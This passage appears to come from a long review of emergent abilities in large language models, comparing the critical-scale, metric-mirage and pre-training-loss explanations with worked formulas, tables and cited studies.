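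Researchers who fit scaling curves have run into the same problem. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that a flat stretch can mean either that the curve has levelled off or that its steep part is still to come. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) successfully extrapolated scores on four-digit addition using a formula that allows for bends in the curve. But it also found that if a bend is sharp enough and lies far enough beyond the largest model tested, no existing method can predict the curve after it. Even averaging over infinitely many training runs wouldn't remove the need for data from large enough models.

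Some flat stretches contain usable information. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an accurate extrapolation for sparse parity, a task in which a network must learn to tell whether the number of ones in four unknown positions of a 40-digit string is odd or even. Networks make no visible progress on this task for the first few hundred training steps. However, each point on the curve was an average over more than 100 networks, while each point on the 2022 curves came from a single model.

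The extrapolation argument is strong, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the existence of a critical scale. All three curves in the table are smooth. Well below the midpoint, accuracy above guessing grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, but the growth is too small to see. A test of ordinary size would therefore show flat scores followed by high ones whether the ability appeared suddenly or grew steadily. Wei, Tay and colleagues themselves found that on six such tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving while accuracy was still flat.

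### The Word in Context episode

The best example of a failure that more scale later reversed comes from a test called Word in Context. Each question gives two sentences that contain the same word and asks whether the word has the same meaning in both, so guessing scores 50%. The largest GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, scored 48.6% with one solved example in the prompt.

Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was at fault. GPT-3 processes text from left to right and was trained to predict the next token. They thought a network that processes text in both directions, or that was trained to restore damaged text, might compare two sentences more easily, and they suggested building one at GPT-3's size. A later system based on Google's T5, which has both features, reached 77.9%, but only after training on the task itself.

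Scaling up the existing design was enough to beat chance. DeepMind's Chinchilla was still at chance at about 5.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, but Google's PaLM 540B, which also reads from left to right, was clearly above it at 2.5 × 10^24. Wei, Tay and colleagues took this as a warning against concluding from a failure at one scale that an approach can't work. Of PaLM's 62B and 540B models, only the larger clearly beat chance, and the comparison is fairly clean because both were trained on the same number of tokens.

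However, the threshold depended on the prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a left-to-right model from Microsoft and NVIDIA with almost as many parameters as PaLM 540B. Hoffmann and colleagues list 270 billion training tokens for it, which gives about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, or about a third of PaLM 540B's compute. The model scored 51.3% with one example in the prompt and 58.5% with several. These scores correspond to a set of 638 questions, for which the standard error near 50% is about 2 points. The model was therefore at chance with one example and more than four standard errors above chance with several. GPT-3 also did better with several examples, scoring 55.3%, but Wei, Tay and colleagues note that this advantage disappeared on the official test questions.

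Later models have beaten guessing with less compute than PaLM 540B. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,185 new questions in the same format, because current models may have seen the originals during training. On these, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 59.1% and the 70-billion-parameter version 75.1%. Meta trained the smaller one on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOPs, less than a third of PaLM 540B's compute. The comparison with PaLM 540B is loose, since the questions differ and Meta had also trained these versions of Llama 3 to follow instructions.

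Zhou and colleagues also found that part of the difficulty comes from how the question is posed. In one pair, "club" means a social or sporting club in one sentence and a decision-making body in the other. The annotators counted these as one meaning, but a model counted them as two. Listing the possible meanings in the prompt raised the average score of six models from 67.7% to 71.9%. Unclear questions would lower a good model's score, but they don't explain why GPT-3 scored no better than chance, because a model that understood the clear cases would still have beaten 50%.

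### Depth and capacity as possible causes

Wei, Tay and colleagues wrote that there were few compelling explanations for why abilities emerge as they do, but suggested two reasons why a task might need a model of a certain size.

Network depth could create a real threshold, because larger models usually have more layers and some tasks may need a minimum number of them. A network passes its input through a stack of layers, and a step that needs the result of an earlier step has to happen in a later layer. A task with l sequential steps might therefore require a number of layers at least proportional to l. A network with too few layers would fail at the task, however well it had learned the individual steps.

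The arithmetic results partly fit this, because longer sums are harder. The largest GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit ones, about 25% of four-digit ones and 9–10% of five-digit ones. But the number of layers doesn't easily explain the jump. The smallest GPT-3 has 12 layers, the 13B model has 40 and the largest has 96. Adding three-digit numbers takes three column sums with carrying, which should fit into 12 layers unless each sum needs several layers.

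Depth also doesn't explain the main finding about chain-of-thought prompting, which is that on GSM8K it helped large models more than small ones. Written steps give a model more computation before its answer, so they should help most in models with too few layers to do the work internally. Lack of depth may explain why small models fail when they have to answer directly, but some other weakness must explain why they also fail with written steps.

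The other suggestion is capacity, since answering questions from memory requires enough parameters to store the relevant facts in compressed form. Between the 7-billion-parameter models and the largest Gopher and Chinchilla, MMLU scores rose most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics, roughly as expected if stored knowledge were the limit. But facts accumulate one at a time, so capacity alone suggests a gradual rise, like the one GPT-3 showed on TriviaQA. Capacity also doesn't explain addition well. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Many of the model's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating the sums rather than recalling them.

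If either depth or capacity were a general cause of emergence, the kinds of task that emerge should reflect it. Wei, Tay and colleagues looked for such a pattern in BIG-Bench and found none. The categories with the highest share of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, telling apart the senses of a word, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share. Depth and capacity may each set a minimum model size for particular tasks, but neither explains all the tasks that emerge.

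### Thresholds that move

Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that an ability doesn't require a fixed amount of compute. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B scored near chance, while PaLM 62B did better despite having fewer parameters and using less training compute than either. They suggested that the reason might be better training data, with more multilingual text and code, or design differences such as how PaLM splits numbers into digits. Nobody had tested these factors separately, because training such large models repeatedly would have cost too much.

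Thresholds can also fall after researchers discover an ability. At first, training LaMDA models to follow instructions helped only those with 68 billion parameters or more. Soon after, Sanh and colleagues produced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models.

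If the threshold depends on data, design and training method, the theory is more plausible but harder to test, because neither a small model that succeeds nor a large one that fails would refute it. Wei, Tay and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which no model beat guessing in 2022, and called such tasks prime candidates for future emergence. They added that some abilities might never emerge, so the theory made no firm prediction about any of these tasks. The theory can be tested only within a family of models that share the same data and design, and in 2022 such families had very few models near the supposed thresholds.

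### Whether "phase transition" is the right term

Physicists use "phase transition" in a stricter sense than Wei, Tay and colleagues did. When iron cools below a critical temperature, the tiny magnets formed by its atoms line up. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity that an experimenter varies. The overall magnetisation is the order parameter, which is zero on one side of the transition and nonzero on the other. Physicists say that the symmetry has broken because the cooled iron has a north pole that points in one particular direction, whereas no direction was special above the critical temperature.

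The obvious order parameter for a language model is its accuracy above guessing. Unlike the magnetisation of hot iron, which symmetry makes zero, a small model's accuracy above guessing need not be exactly zero. The physicist Ross McKenzie discusses this difference in *Emergence* (2025), a long review of the subject across the sciences. He notes that AI researchers are struggling to agree on measures that show clear discontinuities. Finding the right order parameter has also been hard in physics, and in several cases it has led to a Nobel Prize.

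A further difficulty is that phase transitions are perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. Anderson made this point in 1972, and McKenzie applies it to language models. In a small sample the transition is gradual, so physicists simulate larger and larger samples and check whether the change becomes steeper at the same temperature. This requires varying size and temperature separately. On the 2022 graphs, model size is part of what the horizontal axis measures, so it isn't clear what the equivalent check would be.

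David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell also object in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that "scale", unlike temperature, stands for billions of interacting parameters and an enormous body of text rather than a single number. PaLM 62B succeeded on tasks that models trained with more compute failed, so a single number for scale doesn't determine which abilities a model has.

They also doubt that a jump in scores justifies the word "emergence". A computer program may suddenly start working when a programmer adds the last missing loop, but nobody would call its behaviour emergent. In physics, emergence means that a system has become organised in a way that lets a few large-scale quantities predict its behaviour. An engineer can calculate the flow of water from its pressure and density without following each molecule. For a language model, the equivalent evidence would be a simple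 internal mechanism that explains the new ability. They think the standard should be especially high for language models because training adjusts every parameter to fit human text, so a new ability might come from what the text contains rather than from any reorganisation of the network.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt a similar standard in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, arguing that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. They would look for a simple circuit that tracks the ability and check that altering it changes the model's behaviour. Researchers have begun to find such evidence for a few abilities, but they have not tested most of the 137 on Wei's list.

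The philosopher Vladimír Havlík defends the word "emergent" in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*. Researchers completely understand the simple arithmetic each artificial neuron does, but nobody can work out from it what the whole network will be able to do. He considers this as good a case of emergence as those in physics or biology. But his argument applies equally to a small network that recognises cats, since no single neuron in it can recognise a cat. The argument may justify calling the abilities of language models emergent, but it gives no reason to expect them to appear at a particular scale.

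McKenzie also thinks that emergence doesn't require a sudden change. He defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. He isn't surprised that the new abilities were hard to predict, because physicists have discovered most new states of matter by accident, in materials they understand far better than anyone understands a language model.

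## The case that the metric produces the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often produces the jump from flat scores to high ones, which the critical-scale theory explains as a change in the models. If a rule gives no credit for partly correct answers, a model's score can stay near zero while the model gets steadily better at choosing each token. The score then rises sharply once most tokens are right.

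### From steady loss to a sudden score

The derivation starts from a scaling law. Suppose that the loss per token on the correct answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N / c)^(−α)

Here c and α are positive constants. Because loss is a negative logarithm, the probability that the model gives to the right token is

p(N) = e^(−loss(N))

Now suppose that the answer is k tokens long and that the test uses exact match, which gives 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If the model's chance of getting each token right doesn't depend on the others, then

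exact match(N) ≈ p(N)^k = e^(−k × loss(N))

The table applies this to a ten-token answer, with a loss that halves each time the model becomes ten times larger.

| Relative scale | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.007 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
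| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0625 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.6 |

On a test with 1,000 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, the next would get about 7 right, and the largest about 535. The biggest proportional gain is from the smallest model to the next, where exact-match accuracy grows about 150-fold, but that gain would be too small to see on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%.

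Longer answers delay the rise in exact match. For an answer of k tokens, exact match reaches one half when the loss per token is 0.69/k, so an answer ten times as long requires a tenth of the loss. In this example, that takes a model about 2,100 times larger. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that requiring k correct parts instead of one multiplies the scale at which success becomes visible by k^(1/α).

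The halving in the table is a generous assumption. At the rate Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text, about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, reducing the loss from 1 to 0.0625 would take 24 orders of magnitude more compute. The comparison is loose, because ordinary text is partly unpredictable and a sum has only one right answer. But the theory requires the loss on the answer to fall much faster than the loss on general text, and the published scaling laws don't guarantee that. Schaeffer and colleagues used the power law only as an illustration and didn't require the loss to follow it exactly.

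### What the formula leaves out

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the tokens in an answer are independent. They acknowledge in a footnote that this isn't true, but keep the assumption because the resulting curves look like the published ones. In arithmetic, a single mistake can make several digits wrong. The sum of 2,998 and 4,005 is 7,003, but a model that ignores every carry gets 6,993, with three of the four digits wrong. When mistakes cluster like this, more answers are completely right than the formula predicts for the same accuracy per token. With ten tokens and 78% accuracy per token, exact match is 8% if the mistakes are independent and 78% if they always occur together.

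Questions also differ in difficulty. The paper's appendix estimates the average score by applying the formula to the average loss, which is an admittedly rough approximation. Suppose the loss over a whole answer is 0.5 on half of the questions and 4.5 on the other half. The average loss is 2.5, for which the formula gives a score of 8%. But the model would solve 61% of the easier questions and 1% of the harder ones, or 31% overall.

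Both corrections raise the scores of weaker models, so compounding should produce a more gradual climb on a real test than in the table. It therefore explains the steepest jumps less completely.

### Partial credit and the Brier score

If the scoring rule causes the jump, scoring the same answers with a different rule should remove it. For written answers, Schaeffer et al. used token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its expected value is roughly k × (1 − p). In the last column of the table, this value falls from 6.3 to 0.6 with no sudden drop.

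Compounding can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, because the model makes only one choice per question. Wei and colleagues raised this objection in 2022, when they called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation". The mirage paper answers that multiple-choice scoring has its own threshold. A model gets 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 in the probability of the correct one changes the score from 0 to 1.

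The Brier score measures the probabilities directly:

Brier score = Σ over options (probability given to the option − target)²

The Brier score measures how far a model's probabilities are from a target of 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. In the same example, it improves only from 0.605 to 0.405. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the share that clear the hurdle rises sharply.

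Even if each question has a threshold, the score on a whole test jumps only if many questions cross their thresholds at about the same scale. If the correct option overtook the other options at widely different scales on different questions, average accuracy would rise gradually. The theory therefore also has to explain why so many of the crossings happen close together.

### GPT-3's arithmetic with new scores and more questions

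Schaeffer and his co-authors first tested the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's interface, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match scores showed the familiar flat stretch and steep rise as the models grew. Edit distance on the same outputs improved steadily.

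They then generated more questions to see whether the smaller models' scores were zero or just too low for the original tests to detect. All four models beat chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit. This is the paper's best evidence because the prediction could easily have failed. If the small models had been unable to add, more questions would only have produced more wrong answers.

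The evidence that the improvement is smooth is weaker, because there were only four models. They did not include the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which left a gap between 1.2 × 10^22 and 3.1 × 10^23 FLOPs that covers most of the range in dispute. A smooth line through the four points can't rule out a jump inside that gap.

Edit distance is also a crude measure of the ability to add. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) argues for partial credit using the sum of 100 and 278, where 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. But edit distance scores 376 and 978 the same, because each has one digit wrong, even though 376 is only 2 below the correct answer and 978 is 600 above it. A model could also earn partial credit by getting the number of digits and the first digit right, which takes only a rough estimate and no carrying.

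Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that users want the whole answer to be right. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. This is a good reason to use exact match when deciding whether to rely on a model. A system that gets 94% of digits right still gets nearly half of its ten-digit answers wrong, so a jump in exact match can be a real jump in usefulness. But such a jump is weak evidence about whether the model itself changed suddenly, which is the question the mirage paper addresses.

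### The pattern in BIG-Bench

The second test looked for a pattern across BIG-Bench. If abilities really appear suddenly, Schaeffer and his co-authors reasoned, they should do so under any reasonable metric. To find candidates, they used an existing "emergence score", which divides the gap between a task's best and worst results by the typical step from one model size to the next:

score = ± (highest − lowest) / √(median of the squared steps)

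The emergence score divides the gap between the best and worst results by the median change from one model size to the next, and it is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst one. Results of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, in order of model size, score 4, while results of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 50 score 50. By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities included only 4 metrics, and two of them, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

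That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks used the two metrics. If most did, most emergent tasks would use them too, whatever caused the jumps. A better comparison holds the task and model constant and changes only the metric. Schaeffer and his co-authors did this for LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On the tasks they examined, the jumps appeared under multiple-choice grade and disappeared under the Brier score.

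"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that some combinations of task, metric and model family would look emergent by chance because there are so many of them. It puts the number at about a million, but its own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000. Chance results are still a concern at that number, particularly for tasks with few questions.

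### Artificial jumps in vision networks

In the third test, Schaeffer and his co-authors tried to create emergent abilities in vision models, where nobody had reported any. Vision researchers generally don't use such harsh metrics, according to Stanford HAI. The team trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then invented a metric that counts a reconstruction as a success only if its squared error is below a fixed cutoff. With certain cutoffs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

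The same effect appeared in networks that classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose smoothly with network size, but the rise became a jump when the networks got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly, especially when few network sizes were plotted.

These experiments show that a metric can create a jump without any sudden change in the networks. They can't establish that this happened in GPT-3 or LaMDA, because the researchers chose the cutoffs and group sizes to produce the effect. The mirage paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

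### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA's loss improved while its scores stayed flat up to about 10^22 FLOPs, which fits the mirage theory well. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at the scale where the scores jumped.

A single power law can't produce such an elbow. If the loss halves at each tenfold step, as in the table, the drops shrink: 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. A curve that starts to fall faster must have a second cause. The elbow was mild for arithmetic, but Wei points to a large one for a task in which the model rewrites words in the International Phonetic Alphabet. Schaeffer and his co-authors accept that some scaling curves may contain real breaks.

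The three multiple-choice tasks raise a different problem. As LaMDA grew, the loss on the correct answers fell, but so did the loss on the wrong ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models giving fewer extremely low probabilities. The early improvement in loss therefore doesn't show that the model was learning to tell right from wrong. The probabilities of right and wrong answers moved apart only at a larger scale, where accuracy also rose. (One of the three tasks had just 32 questions, so its curve is noisy.)

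Wei and colleagues also re-scored three tasks with written answers using metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. The jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues make a good case that those two metrics can still produce jumps, because in their simulations both changed sharply when the error rate per token changed slightly, for example from 5% to 10%. BLEU usually looks for matching runs of up to four words, so a correct three-word answer can score zero. Partial credit removes a jump only if the credit grows roughly in line with the number of correct tokens.

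Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models with a variant of the Brier score that measures only how much probability the correct option gets relative to the others. The curve for questions in Persian became smooth, as the mirage theory predicts, but performance on MMLU and a BIG-Bench arithmetic task still rose sharply.

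Sorting the questions by how well smaller models had done on them shows why the average score stayed flat before rising. Scores on the hardest questions fell with scale before rising, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. These opposite trends cancelled out until both groups improved together. One of the hard questions asks which way heat doesn't flow. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs assigned an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't", and 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy".

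This result gives the flat stretch a cause other than the metric, because the average hid changes in the models. However, some of the dip on the easy questions may come from how the questions were sorted. A question can count as easy because the small models' habits happen to match the right answer, and that match tends to disappear in larger models.

Schaeffer himself later qualified the case for the Brier score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed individual questions from twelve multiple-choice tests across five families of models. On one set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the probability of the correct answer was measured relative to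 the other options, and the Brier score did no better.

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a model chooses among four options and gives the correct one a probability of 0.4. If it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly among the wrong options, it chooses correctly and its Brier score is 0.48. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it chooses wrongly and its Brier score is 0.72. Knowing how the correct option's probability will grow with scale therefore isn't enough to predict either accuracy or the Brier score.

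Whether the jump can be predicted is therefore partly a separate question from whether the underlying improvement is smooth. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Tianshi Li of Northeastern University replied there that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show a jump, or when. A smooth curve found after testing the large model isn't a forecast. Wei wrote in 2023 that he would consider a smooth substitute metric that predicted exact match very significant, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of one.

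*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. The exceptions include sharp changes that researchers, including Du and colleagues, have observed in continuous metrics. This seems right, given the elbows in LaMDA's loss and the results for MMLU.

### Compounding errors in chains of reasoning

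The mirage paper didn't test chain-of-thought prompting, but its formula also applies if k is the number of reasoning steps. Windows on Theory points out that one wrong step can make the final answer wrong, so success should rise sharply as the steps become more reliable. GSM8K scores give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that every problem takes four steps with equal and independent chances of success, so that the accuracy per step is the fourth root of the final score. With chain-of-thought prompting, LaMDA 8B's score of 1.6% would then correspond to 36% per step, and LaMDA 137B's score of 14.3% to 61%. An increase of about 70% in accuracy per step would therefore produce a ninefold increase in the score.

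The same calculation shows how a crossover can happen without any jump, since two smooth curves can cross at a definite scale. Worked steps help if the accuracy per step, raised to the fourth power, exceeds the score for answering directly. LaMDA 8B scored 3.2% directly, so it needed 42% per step but had only 36%. LaMDA 137B scored 6.5% directly, so it needed 50% per step and had 61%.

This is only an illustration, because it works backwards from the final scores instead of measuring the steps. It also leaves open why a small model's steps are so unreliable. The choice of metric can't be the whole explanation, since Wei, Wang and colleagues scored both prompts by the same rule. Wei and colleagues raised a related objection, that a lack of partial credit doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance.

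Later work on long tasks uses the same formula and has found its limits. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) solves it for the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s, given an accuracy of p per step:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 90% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. With 99% accuracy, the task can be 69 steps long, and with 99.9% it can be 693, so small improvements in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. But in the paper's experiments, accuracy per step varied during a task, and models could sometimes correct their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". According to the survey, the evidence suggests that runs either go fine or go badly off course.

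*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) presents HRMCR, a Korean test that records where a model's solution first goes wrong. Programs generate the questions, which are about Korean customs, along with step-by-step solutions. The paper tests 20 models on 50 questions about dates and 50 about zodiac signs. In one date question, a speaker says on Korea's Foundation Day in 1993 that "the day before yesterday" was their birthday, and the model must give the lunar date three days after that birthday. The model has to know that the holiday falls on 3 October, count back to 1 October and forward to 4 October, then convert the result to the lunar calendar.

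Son and colleagues report scores near zero for models trained with less than 2 × 10^25 FLOPs and a sharp rise after that, but this threshold doesn't fit their own data. They place the start of the rise at Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. By their formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, it took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOPs to train, less than a tenth of the stated threshold. Even this lower figure is more than ten times the compute at which chain-of-thought prompting first clearly helped on GSM8K.

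They then fitted straight lines to the smaller models' scores at each step. The lines predicted the larger models' scores well at every step except the last, where the larger models did much better than predicted. In the zodiac questions, the last step is mostly simple division, which the researchers didn't consider a likely emergent ability. They suggested that errors accumulating across the steps cause the jump and that breaking the task into smaller steps would reveal steady progress.

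The step-by-step results point to a different explanation. GPT-4o judged each answer and identified the first wrong step, so the scores show how many answers were still correct before the last step. The table gives the counts for the 50 zodiac questions.

| Model | Correct up to the last step | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 11 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 14 | 8 |
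| Qwen2.5 72B | 14 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 |
| o1 | 28 | 28 |

The three Qwen models had the same number of answers go wrong before the last step, so earlier errors can't explain why their final scores differ. Last-step success differs even more between the Qwen models and five weaker models trained with less compute than Qwen2.5-14B, including EXAONE 32B. The weaker models reached the last step correctly 23 times in total and got that step right once, or about 4% of the time. The Qwen models got it right 24 times out of 42, or 57%.

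The last step could still have several parts whose errors compound, as Son and colleagues suspected. To name a zodiac animal, a model has to divide the birth year by 12, find the remainder and remember which animal it stands for, and some questions have two possible birth years. But the date questions show that one missing skill can have the same effect. OpenAI's o1-mini was correct up to the last step on 16 of them but got all 16 final answers wrong because it failed each conversion to the lunar calendar. It was also correct up to the last step on 22 zodiac questions, and it answered all of those correctly.

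## The case that the threshold lies in pre-training loss

Training compute is only a rough guide to how much a model learned. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of compute. On their graphs, models of very different sizes follow the same curve, and scores on several hard tests rise above chance at the same loss.

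### Equal compute, unequal loss

Hoffmann and colleagues, who introduced Chinchilla, fitted a formula for loss in terms of the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The N term shrinks as the model grows, and the D term shrinks as the training text grows. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same training compute, but Chinchilla has fewer parameters and was trained on more text. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, with 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

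The table uses the formula to estimate what it would take to reach a loss of 2.1, an arbitrary value.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 540 million | out of reach | – |
| 1.5 billion | 7.6 trillion | 6.8 × 10^22 |
| 6 billion | 500 billion | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| 32 billion | 160 billion | 3.0 × 10^22 |
| 175 billion | 93 billion | 9.7 × 10^22 |

The least efficient route takes about five times as much compute as the most efficient. The smallest model could never reach the target loss, because its loss would stay above 2.12 however much text it was trained on. With only 33 billion tokens, even an infinitely large model would miss the target, ending at 2.16. An ability that appeared at a fixed loss would therefore appear at different amounts of compute in different model families. The constants come from DeepMind's own training text, so they are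 only a rough guide to other models.

This helps explain how later small models caught up with GPT-3. Meta's LLaMA-13B, trained on about a trillion tokens with a quarter of GPT-3's compute, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. The formula gives them nearly the same loss, 2.02 for LLaMA-13B and 2.00 for GPT-3. Du and colleagues attribute LLaMA's success to better text filtering as well as more tokens.

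### Thirty-one models on one corpus

It isn't obvious that pre-training loss should determine scores. A score depends on the loss on particular answers, while pre-training loss is an average over all the training text. Two models with the same average could be good at different things.

Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University tested this by keeping the training text, tokenizer and network design fixed. The text was four parts English to one part Chinese, and the English was 80% web pages and 10% code. They trained models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens and one with 32 billion on 2.5 trillion, saving a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 more models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each of these needed its own run because training usually ends with smaller and smaller adjustments that improve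 the model, and a copy saved partway through a longer run hasn't had them.

They tested the models on six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese.

| Task | English test | Chinese test | Scores as loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | rise from the start |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | ClozeT | rise from the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | rise from the start |
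| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | rise from the start |
| Exam questions | MMLU | C-Eval | near chance until about 2.2 |
| Math problems, with chain-of-thought prompting | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | near chance until about 2.2 |

Scores from the three large runs fell on a single curve in each of the twelve tests when plotted against loss, but formed separate curves in most tests when plotted against compute. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 for TriviaQA, where −1 would mean that every fall in loss brought a higher score. It was weaker for MMLU, at −0.80, because scores did not change with loss along the flat part of the curve. The 28 smaller models also followed common curves, but their scores on the four hard tests never rose much above chance.

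Published results for LLaMA and for Pythia, a family of open models, showed the same agreement between sizes on easier tasks, except early in LLaMA-65B's training. These results couldn't confirm the threshold, because the largest Pythia doesn't beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K and Meta hadn't published LLaMA's intermediate scores on those tests. Du and colleagues also found similar turning points for their own models on three BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent.

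Improvement began suddenly once loss fell below 2.2, but scores then climbed gradually, so the curves bend rather than jump. The evidence that scores were flat above that loss is strongest on MMLU, whose 14,042 questions give a standard error of under 0.4 percentage points for scores near 25%. GSM8K is much smaller, so very low success rates could go unnoticed there.

### Where a loss of 2.2 falls in compute

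The paper lists parameters and tokens for every run, so C ≈ 6 × N × D gives the compute.

| Models | Compute by the end of training (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| 28 smaller models | at most 9 × 10^21 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 3 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| 6 billion parameters, 3 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 32 billion parameters, 2.5 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 |

All the models that stayed near chance on the four hard tests used less than 10^22 FLOPs. Du and colleagues describe the same turning point for all three large runs. The longest of the smaller runs at 1.5 billion parameters used 4.5 × 10^21 FLOPs and the large run used 2.7 × 10^22, so if the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed the turning point, it did so between those two figures. For the 6-billion-parameter model, the range is 9 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^23. Both ranges include 10^22, so the results agree well with the 2022 finding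 that MMLU scores rose above chance somewhere above that scale. They agree less well with a threshold in parameters, because models far smaller than those of 2022 could pass the turning point.

Du and colleagues tested GSM8K only with worked steps in the prompt, so they addressed a narrower question about chain-of-thought prompting than Wei, Wang and colleagues did. Du and colleagues' curve shows the loss at which a model starts to solve problems this way. Without scores for standard prompting, it can't show when the steps stop hurting performance, and that crossover could occur at a different loss.

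### Testing the metric explanation

Du and colleagues also tested whether the bend came from scoring answers as right or wrong. They re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the average probability a model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The probability stayed near 25% until the loss reached the threshold and then rose, but the Brier score started to improve before the threshold.

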